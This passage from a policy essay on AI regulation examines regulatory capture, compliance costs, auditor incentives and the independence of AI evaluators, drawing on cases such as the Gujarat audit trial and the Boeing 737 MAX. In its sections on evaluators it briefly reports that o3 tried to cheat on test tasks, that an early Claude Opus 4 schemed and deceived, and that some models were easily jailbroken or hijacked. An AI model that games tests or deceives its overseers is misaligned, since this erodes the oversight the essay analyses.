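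### Baptists, bootleggers and Anthropic

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance between two groups that never had to meet. Both benefited from laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable public reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial motive to support the laws because their lawful competitors had to close.

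The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. On this view, a developer that would profit from a strict licensing law can rely on advocates who sincerely fear a catastrophe to argue for it. But the theory doesn't show whether the advocates are right. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the law may be worth having even though a large company profits from it.

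Opponents of regulation can form the same alliance. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a swift and aggressive campaign to portray AI rules as needless bureaucracy that harms innovation. People who sincerely worry about losing a technology race with China may support it, as may companies that simply want lower costs.

Dickinson makes a stronger case that AI is especially open to capture. Citing Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), he points to rapid change, the companies' superior information and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who don't understand the technology ask the companies for help, and a company can then recommend its own practices as the standard. Competitors that work differently have to change, while that company doesn't.

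David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because it sells its models to tens of thousands of them.

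The revenue threshold in SB 53 is good evidence that the law was not a trap for small competitors. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was behind the wave of state legislation is also doubtful. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025, and many of the state laws he lists deal with faked images, hiring decisions or consumer data, which have little to do with frontier safety. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture that serve the accuser's own interests. But a possible financial motive doesn't prove bad faith by either Sacks or Anthropic.

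Amodei's reply is less complete on rivals of Anthropic's size. A law that requires safety plans adds little work for a developer that already writes them, and more for a large competitor that doesn't. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. Still, a developer's public support for such a law is far from the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss require.

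### What a fixed cost does to competitors

Some costs of regulation hardly depend on a company's size. A safety team, a set of tests and an outside audit might cost $10 million a year however many customers the company has.

| Annual revenue | A $10 million cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% |

The cost would barely affect the largest company, but it might use up the smallest company's entire profit. If the rule applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the smallest would pay nothing, and the rule could no longer directly keep it out of the market.

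The threshold creates a smaller problem for a company just below it. Suppose a company with revenue of $499 million keeps 20 per cent of each additional dollar as profit. Another $6 million in revenue would earn it $1.2 million but oblige it to spend $10 million. It would need about $50 million in extra revenue to cover that. A company that expects to double in size will accept the cost, but a slow-growing one might put off a product or sell itself to a larger firm. A legislature can soften the effect by phasing in the duties.

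Revenue is also a poor measure of some competitors' resources. A new frontier developer may have almost no sales but $1 billion from investors, and $10 million is only 1 per cent of that. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers to entry because a single training run costs a billion dollars. At that scale, the price of computing power keeps out far more companies than any audit would.

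Delay can hurt a newcomer more than paperwork does. If a company has $100 million in the bank and spends $10 million a month, a 60-day wait before release uses up a fifth of its money. A company with $50 billion in revenue can keep selling its older models in the meantime. A large developer's requests for particular waiting periods and for a higher or lower threshold are therefore better evidence of whether it is trying to exclude small rivals than its general statements for or against regulation.

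California's 2018 consumer privacy law shows that large companies can help weaken a rule and still gain an advantage if it costs their smaller competitors relatively more. Dickinson recounts that a property developer had paid for a ballot initiative with strict privacy rights, and that legislators hurried to pass their own law to head it off. Lobbyists and industry insiders helped soften that law, which gave large companies weaker duties than the initiative would have. In a later assessment, the state predicted that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson accepts that the law expanded users' rights and that everyone may have acted in good faith.

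### Safety as a way around binding rules

The opposite charge is that companies adopt safety measures so that governments won't impose any. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that techniques for privacy, fairness and safety also serve as ways to influence the law. They discuss federated learning, in which a model learns from data on many devices without the data being copied to a central place. This can protect people's privacy, but a company could also argue that it never collected the data and so the rules on collection don't apply to it, even though its model still benefits from the data.

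Yew and Judge make a similar argument about evaluations and alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developer intends. If a company designs the tests and then persuades officials that passing them means a model is safe, it has helped to write the rule it will have to follow. The better the tests are, the more persuasive the company will be. This argument is about the effects of the practice and doesn't show why a company adopted it. A developer can build a useful test because its staff fear an accident, and also welcome a legislator's decision that no law is necessary.

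OpenAI's own statements give more direct evidence. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, arguing that the EU should not treat general-purpose systems such as its own as high-risk in themselves. The two positions are compatible, since Altman was talking about future models and the paper dealt with the models of 2022. But OpenAI opposed a specific burden in the EU and supported a future one in the US, as critics of safety talk would expect. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

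Interviewees in that study mentioned industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act and to raise its computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. These attempts suggest that, in Europe at least, much of the industry wanted weaker rules, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals would usually seek narrower exemptions and lower thresholds. The interviews took place before OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 and Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block releases. Those proposals may show a change of mind, but a national law can also replace stricter state laws, and a company's support means little until the text makes clear whether the law would do that.

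### Do technology firms seek barriers?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, claims that the technology industry has been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He worries more that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from other groups whose work AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. They might ask it, for example, to require that a licensed professional review every AI answer. Google and Facebook, which Dickinson discusses, would then be only two of many groups lobbying the regulator.

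The interviews partly support Ball. Only three interviewees raised the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought developers weren't yet trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't turned their models into successful businesses. That reason is much weaker now that AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Ball cites only one work for his claim, Lina Khan's study of how Amazon grew by working around existing antitrust law. Khan's study helps to explain why one firm didn't need new barriers, but it doesn't survey what technology companies have lobbied for.

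Ball's claim also has counterexamples. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have raised the cost of entry, whatever his reasons for making it. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House a letter that described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled and, according to Dickinson, recommended a ban on its models. Anthropic has long supported limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which also slow its Chinese competitors. Each company gave security reasons that many officials with no stake in either company share. Ball's claim is plausible for domestic start-ups but much weaker for foreign rivals, because companies can cite security and a ban would not offend voters.

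### Joint standards and the antitrust exemption

Developers have reportedly asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety. The exemption could cover the joint standards that the Accord's signatories promised. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Ball thinks developers risk an investigation if they share safety information directly with each other, and therefore need an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already acts as one and announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025.

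Companies can lobby together without an antitrust exemption. In the 1950s, a group of eastern railways ran a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued, but in *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't prohibit a joint campaign for legislation, even one intended to hurt a competitor. Frontier developers can therefore already jointly ask Congress for rules that would burden their rivals.

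A narrow exemption from competition law might let AI developers exchange reports of dangerous model behaviour, or test each other's safeguards, without discussing prices or customers. A broader one might let them agree to postpone new models. Suppose that three developers each plan a release in January and agree to wait until July for more safety work. If one of the models would have attacked computer networks, the public benefits from the delay. But the three developers also stop competing for half a year, each can keep charging for its old model, and customers can't easily tell whether the delay was necessary.

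The government can supervise such agreements. Under the Defense Production Act, companies can already make voluntary agreements for national defence. If the government sponsors the agreement and federal officials attend the meetings, the companies have a legal defence against antitrust claims. Supervision makes it harder for companies to slip in a deal on prices, but it also gives the supervising officials influence over companies that want to keep that legal defence.

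An unsupervised vote on a technical standard can shut out a competitor. The American National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which would have competed with steel ones. Steel companies argued that plastic pipes could give off toxic fumes in a fire, and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the campaign had no immunity from antitrust law, even though the companies hoped that governments would adopt the result. If an antitrust exemption for AI covered votes on safety standards, a developer shut out in this way could have no right to sue.

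## How auditors and evaluators lose their independence

A company that can't change a rule may still benefit if the people who check its compliance are lenient. An auditor who wants to keep the company as a client has a reason to write a mild report, even without a bribe.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in an AI developer's safety controls. The developer pays the auditor $1 million a year and would normally stay for another five years. If the auditor reports the fault, there is an even chance that the developer will hire someone else, so reporting it has an expected cost of $2.5 million. If the auditor calls the fault minor, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will find out, which would cost the auditor $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of the false report is $0.5 million, so the auditor gains $2 million on average by understating the fault.

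An auditor who cares only about money will shade a bad report if

p × F × T > q × L

Here p is the chance that a bad report loses the client, F is the yearly fee, T is the number of years at stake, q is the chance that someone catches a false report, and L is the auditor's loss if caught. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the auditor to gain nothing by shading the report.

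| Term | In the example | Break-even value | A reform that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of losing the client | 50% | 10% | Someone other than the client chooses the auditor |
| F, yearly fee | $1 million | $200,000 | A limit on what an auditor may earn from one client |
| T, years at stake | 5 | 1 | Short, fixed terms |
| q, chance of being caught | 5% | 25% | Independent rechecks |
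| L, cost of being caught | $10 million | $50 million | Heavier fines, or a ban from auditing |

Smaller changes can work together. If p fell to 20 per cent and q rose to 10 per cent, both sides would equal $1 million. The effect of a higher fee depends on who pays it. If the client pays, the auditor becomes more anxious to please the client, but if the payer is a regulator who can dismiss dishonest auditors, the auditor has more to lose by lying.

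The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many auditors honest. It also leaves out some reasons to be lenient. Other developers may avoid an auditor with a reputation for strictness, and an auditor who has decided the result in advance can save money by skipping the tests. Mild wording is also hard to prove false. If the chance of being caught fell to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be $250 million to keep the auditor honest.

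### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution control in India. In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. The state's High Court then ordered heavily polluting factories to undergo yearly audits, with the results going to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

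Under the court's scheme, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But the factories chose and paid them, and hardly anyone checked their readings. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred that auditors often hadn't taken all the measurements.

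The researchers and the board tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that qualified for an audit by a private firm, and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
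3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

In the formula, random assignment and central payment lowered p, the repeat visits raised q, and the bonus raised L by making inaccuracy expensive.

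Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors placed 73 per cent of factories just under the limit, at three quarters of it or more, compared with 19 per cent in the rechecks. If factories had been keeping their pollution just within the law, the rechecks would have shown a similar cluster. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

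The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at factories covered by the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of factories as just below the particle limit, while rechecks found only 14 per cent in that range.

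Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits changed the behaviour of factories that expected the board to punish them. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

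Duflo and her colleagues tested the four reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they didn't assign it at random. They also warn that the rechecking teams might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

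J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the state's new rules would require random assignment and double-checking. Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. But 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, found that in 2019 officials were still only reading the audit reports, and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. Without those visits, an auditor who lies is much less likely to be caught.

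An AI evaluator could repeat a test on the same version of a model, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings. A judgement that a company supervises its AI agents adequately is harder to recheck, because two honest auditors may disagree. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about audits that produce measurements than about those that produce opinions.

### When the borrower pays for the rating

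Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings. It then switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had already begun doing. The two agencies often rated the same bond, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could use Moody's ratings to separate the effect of S&P's switch from general shifts in the bond market.

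S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers, and no different afterwards. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, according to a summary by Jiang and colleagues. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

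The design is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because S&P chose when to change. The higher ratings also weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might previously have been too strict. But then its ratings should also have risen for bonds that brought in small fees, and they didn't.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for their ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The ratings therefore ranked the bonds roughly correctly, but an agency can do that and still rate all of them too generously. An AI evaluator could similarly rank five models correctly by danger while calling all five safe.

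Credit rating agencies also face a conflict of interest when investors pay them. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Many investors have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they too profit from generous ratings. An AI customer who needs a favourable audit to satisfy an insurer might similarly prefer a lenient auditor as much as the developer does.

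Long relationships can also affect a rating. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer ties to an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. This supports limiting how long an auditor may keep a client, although Gujarat's three-year limit did little good while nobody checked the readings.

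### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's employees carry out some of the safety checks that the company would otherwise have to request from the agency. An employee who reports a concern to the FAA may upset the company that pays their salary. In the formula, F is then the employee's whole salary, and T may be the rest of their career.

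The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the FAA's system for delegating checks to Boeing staff did not ensure that those staff were independent enough.

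In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). These experts worked for the government, so their pay and promotion did not depend on Boeing, but they still depended on managers who sided with the company.

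Congressional staff from both parties criticized Boeing's influence over the FAA. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee called the FAA's failure regulatory capture in their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

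The case is weaker evidence about delegation in general. The same watchdog credited the FAA with an excellent safety record, and found that the agency and Boeing had followed the established process for the 737 MAX. Nobody can know whether independent inspectors would have caught the fault, and they might have shared the wrong assumptions Boeing's engineers made about how pilots would react. The evidence of pressure on the FAA is strong, but it doesn't show how much that pressure contributed to the disaster.

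### How AI evaluators depend on developers

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American and European auditing systems, from aviation to medical software, and divides an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging it. A frontier developer can influence all three steps through payment, access and control over publication.

Private evaluators are funded in different ways. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and credits to run them. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, sells tests and security research to frontier developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, started with philanthropic grants and has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

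OpenAI said in a November 2025 post on external testing that it offers outside testers payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. This prevents the crudest abuse, which is paying for a favorable result, but an auditor may still worry about next year's contract, which a developer can decline to renew without giving a reason.

An evaluator who takes no money from developers still needs access to their models. Suppose early access to one developer's models is worth $1 million a year to a non-profit group because it attracts donors and skilled staff. If a harsh report has an even chance of ending five years of access, the group faces the same expected loss of $2.5 million as the paid auditor. Losing access to one developer's models would do less harm to a group that tests models from several, unless the other developers also become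 wary of it.

METR's work for OpenAI shows that access can come with conditions. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it had about three weeks and could not read the model's internal reasoning. That August, OpenAI showed METR GPT-5's reasoning and other confidential information. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said it did not apply to METR's other published reports.

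A developer has good reasons to check a report for trade secrets or instructions that could help an attacker. But a general right of approval would also let the developer soften conclusions, and readers couldn't see what it had removed. OpenAI says it reviews outside reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is narrower, but a dispute over accuracy may well be about the finding itself.

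People move between evaluators and developers, as they do between government and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The risk to independence is greater for a junior evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer, because a mild report might improve their chances and no disclosure rule would reveal that hope.

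### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying.

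Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have insisted on telling the contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. It had promised verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch held back a separate set of problems to check whether it did.

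There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but the arrangement was still a poor one because it let a developer announce its own score on a test without outsiders knowing that it had paid for the test and seen the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems, so Epoch's lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's was false. But it does show that an institute funded by OpenAI could publish a result that embarrassed the company.

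### Philanthropic funders

Evaluators often turn to charitable donors to avoid depending on developers. In 2024 METR announced $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to finance large projects. A donor can't block a report's release and usually has nothing to sell, but it can still stop funding the evaluator.

The same formula applies to evaluators funded by donors, though the pressure may be to exaggerate risks rather than understate them. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $1 million a year because its staff believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The evaluator finds that a feared model is harmless, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the foundation will lose interest and cancel the next five years of grants if it reports this. An honest report would then cost the evaluator an expected $1 million. If nobody is likely to recheck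 its findings, the evaluator has a reason to exaggerate the danger. This incentive is smaller than the paid auditor's only because of the assumed 20 per cent chance, which could be higher for an evaluator with a single donor.

METR has published at least one result that donors worried about rapid progress might not have expected. In July 2025 it reported a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19 per cent slower, although they had expected to work faster. An evaluator that only wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to publish this, though one result doesn't establish a group's independence.

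Some donors also have a financial interest in a developer. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has funded both Apollo Research and Epoch AI. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found bias in a loosely similar situation. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's, and the agency rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when they came from companies in which these shareholders had invested.

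Shareholders in a rating agency have more direct power over it than a charity has over its grantees, so the comparison is only a reason to ask whether these evaluators favour Anthropic. A researcher could test this by comparing their findings on Anthropic with their findings on its competitors. The few published results don't suggest favouritism. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against using it, inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often.

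### Government testers

UK AISI and CAISI receive public money, so a developer can't cut their income. But developers in Britain and the United States usually grant early access to their models voluntarily, and can delay or restrict it after an unwelcome report. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access by law.

UK AISI's first published results show one way an evaluator can work within this dependence. In May 2024 it reported that all five models it tested were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing safeguards, but it identified the models only by colour. The public learned of a weakness across the industry but could not tell which company had the best protection. UK AISI has since become more direct, naming the models in its July 2026 report on unauthorised actions.

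In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need the company's goodwill to do this, because anyone can download the models. CAISI found them less capable than leading American models and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. But an American agency has other reasons to be hard on a Chinese company, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI would be equally blunt about an American developer that could end its access.

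Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests of AI models and supervise private firms that do more routine audits. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. They found that public bodies were heavily involved at every stage of aviation safety, yet the FAA missed the faults in the 737 MAX. Public auditors therefore need protection from their own managers as well as from companies.

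### Findings that companies did not want

Evaluators have often published results that developers would not have chosen to publish. METR reported in April 2025 that o3 tried to cheat in 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts at test tasks. In August 2026 METR published its findings on the attack on Hugging Face, although its investigation depended on OpenAI's records. These cases, along with Apollo's warning about Claude and UK AISI's report on unauthorised actions, count against the view that evaluators stay silent in return for access.

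Published findings don't show how often evaluators soften or drop harsh ones. If evaluators made 20 unwelcome findings and published ten, those ten would look like proof of independence, even though half of the findings were missing. In Gujarat, the researchers solved this problem by measuring the pollution themselves. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI audits.

Circumstances also made some of these findings easier to publish. Hugging Face had already revealed the attack when METR investigated it, so OpenAI had less to gain from secrecy. Apollo's warning concerned an early version of Claude, and Anthropic said the later version it released had largely corrected the problem. A better test of independence would be a severe finding, known only to the developer and the evaluator, about a finished model a few days before its release.

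### Embedded evaluators and the Accord's auditors

The Accord doesn't name any auditors, so each company chooses its own. Unless their contracts prevent it, these auditors will face the incentives in the original example, and a company that dislikes a report can look for a more agreeable auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. A company should find it much harder to hide a problem from evaluators who work inside it, but evaluators who work beside its staff every day may also come to share their views. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had this problem with its bank examiners, some of whom worked inside the banks they supervised. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Fed's failings before the financial crisis and found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. One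 supervisor told him that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Evaluators' independence depends largely on who employs them and who can remove them. If the developer can end an evaluator's placement, the evaluator risks losing the job with each serious finding. A developer gains little by complaining about a strict evaluator when an outside organisation pays the evaluators and chooses their replacements. The right to publish also matters, because evaluators who can report problems only to the company's managers leave the decision about what to do to people who may already know about the problems.

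Close access also makes an evaluator's work harder to check. Outsiders could repeat METR's tests on a publicly available model, but they can't see the internal messages, training records and security logs that an embedded evaluator sees. If the evaluator reports no problems, only someone with similar access could show that the report is wrong.

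## How officials can use safety powers for other ends

An official who can delay or ban a model may use that power to get something unrelated to safety from the developer. The official has less to fear from the developer than an evaluator who may go easy on it for fear of losing access.

In capture theory, a company gets a rule it wants. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the law professor and economist Fred McChesney described the opposite case, in which a politician threatens a company with a rule it doesn't want and then accepts something in exchange for dropping it. McChesney called this rent extraction because the politician takes part of the return ("rent", in economists' language) that the company earns on its own investments.

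### Paying to be left alone

*"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* (McChesney, 2002) gives the example of a new tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer. Brewers would sell and earn less, so they would pay up to the amount of their lost earnings to stop it. Those payments would go to politicians' campaigns, whereas the tax would go to the treasury. Illinois politicians call such a proposal a "fetcher bill" because it fetches money from its opponents. In 1987 Jim Leach, a congressman from Iowa, introduced a bill to curb speculation in financial futures, and an Illinois colleague told him that it was shaping up as a fetcher. Leach may well have meant his bill seriously, so even large contributions don't prove that a bill's author wanted them.

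Suppose a proposed testing rule would cost an AI developer $40 million. An official hints that the rule could disappear if the developer builds its next data centre in the official's home state, which would cost $15 million more than its preferred site. If the developer is sure that the rule will otherwise pass, it saves $25 million by agreeing. If it sees only a 30 per cent chance of the rule passing, it refuses, because the expected cost of refusing is $12 million, less than the extra $15 million for the site. The official therefore gains by appearing determined to pass the rule. A developer that agrees is still $15 million worse off than if nobody had proposed the rule, whereas a company that captures a rule benefits from it.

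A company can offer an official concessions other than money. McChesney mentions that it might endorse a politician, keep a factory open, or stay silent about a law it would normally oppose. Silence could be valuable to an official who regulates AI, because developers are often the best-informed critics of AI policy.

The evidence that politicians deliberately threaten regulation to extract money is suggestive at best. In 1975 Congress ordered the FTC to begin work on a rule for used-car sales, and in 1982 it vetoed the rule. McChesney cites a count of 251 legislators who supported the veto and stood for re-election that year. The car dealers' association gave money to 89 per cent of them, but to only 22 per cent of the 125 who had voted against the dealers. This fits rent extraction, but it also fits dealers rewarding their supporters. In a review for the Independent Institute, D. Eric Schansberg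 asks why a politician who favours gun control would threaten gun owners if the money they raise goes to that politician's opponents. He also asks why companies put up with extortion instead of funding challengers.

### The tollbooth study

If officials can sell relief from rules, they have a reason to create more rules. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002) call this the tollbooth view in *The Regulation of Entry*. They tested it on the rules for starting an ordinary small company in 85 countries in 1999, recording the number of official procedures, the minimum time they took and their cost. Starting a company took two procedures and two days in Canada, 19 procedures and at least 149 business days in Mozambique, and about ten procedures and 47 business days on average.

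Djankov and colleagues found no sign that countries with more of these rules had better products or less pollution, as one would expect if the rules protected the public. They did find more corruption in those countries. Among countries with similar incomes, having ten fewer procedures was associated with 0.8 of a standard deviation less corruption, roughly the difference between France and Italy. More democratic countries also had fewer procedures, although one would expect the governments most answerable to the public to have more of them if the rules mainly served the public.

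The study compares countries at one point in time, so it can't show that procedures cause corruption. Corrupt officials might add procedures, or weak courts might lead to both. The corruption scores also measure how corrupt people believe a country to be. Most importantly for AI, the researchers studied a standard company exempt from rules specific to its industry, including environmental ones. The results are good evidence that permits can serve the officials who issue them, but weak evidence about a licence for a dangerous product, where the reviewer may find a danger the applicant missed.

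### Conditions that make misuse easy

An official with another aim needs room to act on it and some protection from being caught. Six conditions help:

- The criteria are vague. If a law forbids "unacceptable risk" without defining it, an official can defend almost any decision.
- The tests are secret. A developer can't show that a rival's model scored worse and went free.
- There are few regulated firms. McChesney points out that politicians would struggle to bargain with 285 million people over a tax of $1 each, but can easily bargain with one organisation. An official can reach every American frontier developer in an afternoon.
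- The official is also a customer. The Pentagon was buying Anthropic's models when it designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026.
- Review is weak. If judges defer to any mention of national security, the official's reasons hardly have to be good.
- Penalties bite before any hearing. A developer can lose months of sales before a court lifts an unlawful ban.

Most of these conditions have innocent explanations, such as the cost of training a frontier model or the need to keep tests of hacking ability away from attackers. A small industry can also be easier to protect, since journalists and legislators will notice when one of five developers gets unusual treatment.

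### Informal pressure

An official can also pressure a company without using any formal power, by letting it know what might happen if it doesn't cooperate. American lawyers call this jawboning. The leading case involved Maria Vullo, who headed the New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that in 2018 she privately raised breaches of insurance law with executives of Lloyd's, the insurance market, and told them she would be less interested in pursuing the breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

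In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA, but she could not threaten insurers with enforcement to punish the NRA for its views. The Court applied a principle from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. As the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, an official may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids her to do directly. The ruling applied even though some of the insurance was illegal. An official who finds a real fault in an AI model could likewise break the law by offering to overlook it if the developer stops criticising the government.

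Telling persuasion from coercion is harder when the official makes no explicit offer. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), several appeals courts look at four factors:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority;
3. whether the listener took the words as a threat;
4. whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

According to the ABA Journal, the Court added that people feel less free to ignore an official who has greater and more direct power over them. A developer can refuse a senator's request to postpone a model much more easily than the same request from the director of the NSA, who decides which models need a federal review.

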